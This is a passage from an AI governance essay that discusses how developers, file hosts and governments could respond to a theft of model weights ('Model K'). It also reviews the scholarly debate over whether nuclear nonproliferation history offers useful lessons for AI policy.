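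The thief and the victim would still share an interest in keeping the file from criminals. The Libyan warhead design shows how a secret copy can leak. Albright traces it to a warhead that China tested in 1966. Pakistan acquired the design from China in the early 1980s, and Khan's network delivered documents to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. The victim could therefore privately urge the other government to keep Model K secure, even while considering sanctions.

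If somebody posts Model K on a file-sharing site, the developer should publish the name and hashes at once. Downloading a terabyte over a 100-megabit home connection takes about 22 hours, so removals in the first day could stop many people from finishing the download. After that, removals mainly keep the file away from casual users, who may give up if the first few links don't work.

The developer should also warn the companies most at risk and give trusted researchers access to the model. This would avoid the situation Meserole described, where malicious people can study a model but most defenders can't. Hosts can stop searching for copies once open-weight models are as capable as the stolen one.

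A criminal who sells the file privately to a few buyers falls between these two cases. Confidential notices and hash lists are most likely to work here, because few copies exist so far. The register's operators have to be ready to change their approach quickly, since any buyer could post the file online.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear history can teach anything useful about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw such lessons and sets out the main objections. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart points out that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Boudreaux and colleagues note that people don't agree on the risks, and Sepasspour adds that AI develops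 quickly and unpredictably.

Other writers have based proposals on the comparison. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an international body similar to the IAEA. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction. In their version, rival states' ability to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure might deter them from trying to dominate with superintelligent AI.

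According to Hatz, Baker answers the objection about detection by arguing that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear arms control, if inspectors focused on chips and developed suitable methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on computing hardware, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They add that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

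Model K's hardware needs support that concession. Inspectors looking for the many thousands of processors in a big training centre would have no reason to notice a single server with eight. Baker's answer may well work for a treaty that limits training, but it offers little help in finding a stolen model, which is already trained.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even if the two fields differ greatly. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In Hatz's view, even finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson.

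This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to discard the comparison altogether. It also makes the comparison hard to fault, because a good fit and a bad fit both count as successes. A bad fit can do harm if officials don't notice it in time. A government that planned for stolen weights as it plans for stolen caesium might spend most of its effort on recovering the file and have no arrangement with the hosts that could slow its spread.

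Some of the objections also matter less than others for a register of thefts. AI's many uses don't make a stolen file harder to describe, and governments can agree to report thefts without agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general. The objection that AI is digital is much more serious because it affects how a developer notices a theft, how police find copies and whether anyone can declare a case closed.

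Yet the nuclear field has always had to protect information as well as material. Hatz cites Ord, who describes how Soviet spies got around the Manhattan Project's security and concludes that important AI ideas would leak too. Stolen weights are more like the Tinners' files than like uranium, and governments have been much less successful at tracking those files than at tracking uranium. The ITDB would record a few grams of uranium found in Bangkok but not a warhead design on a computer there.
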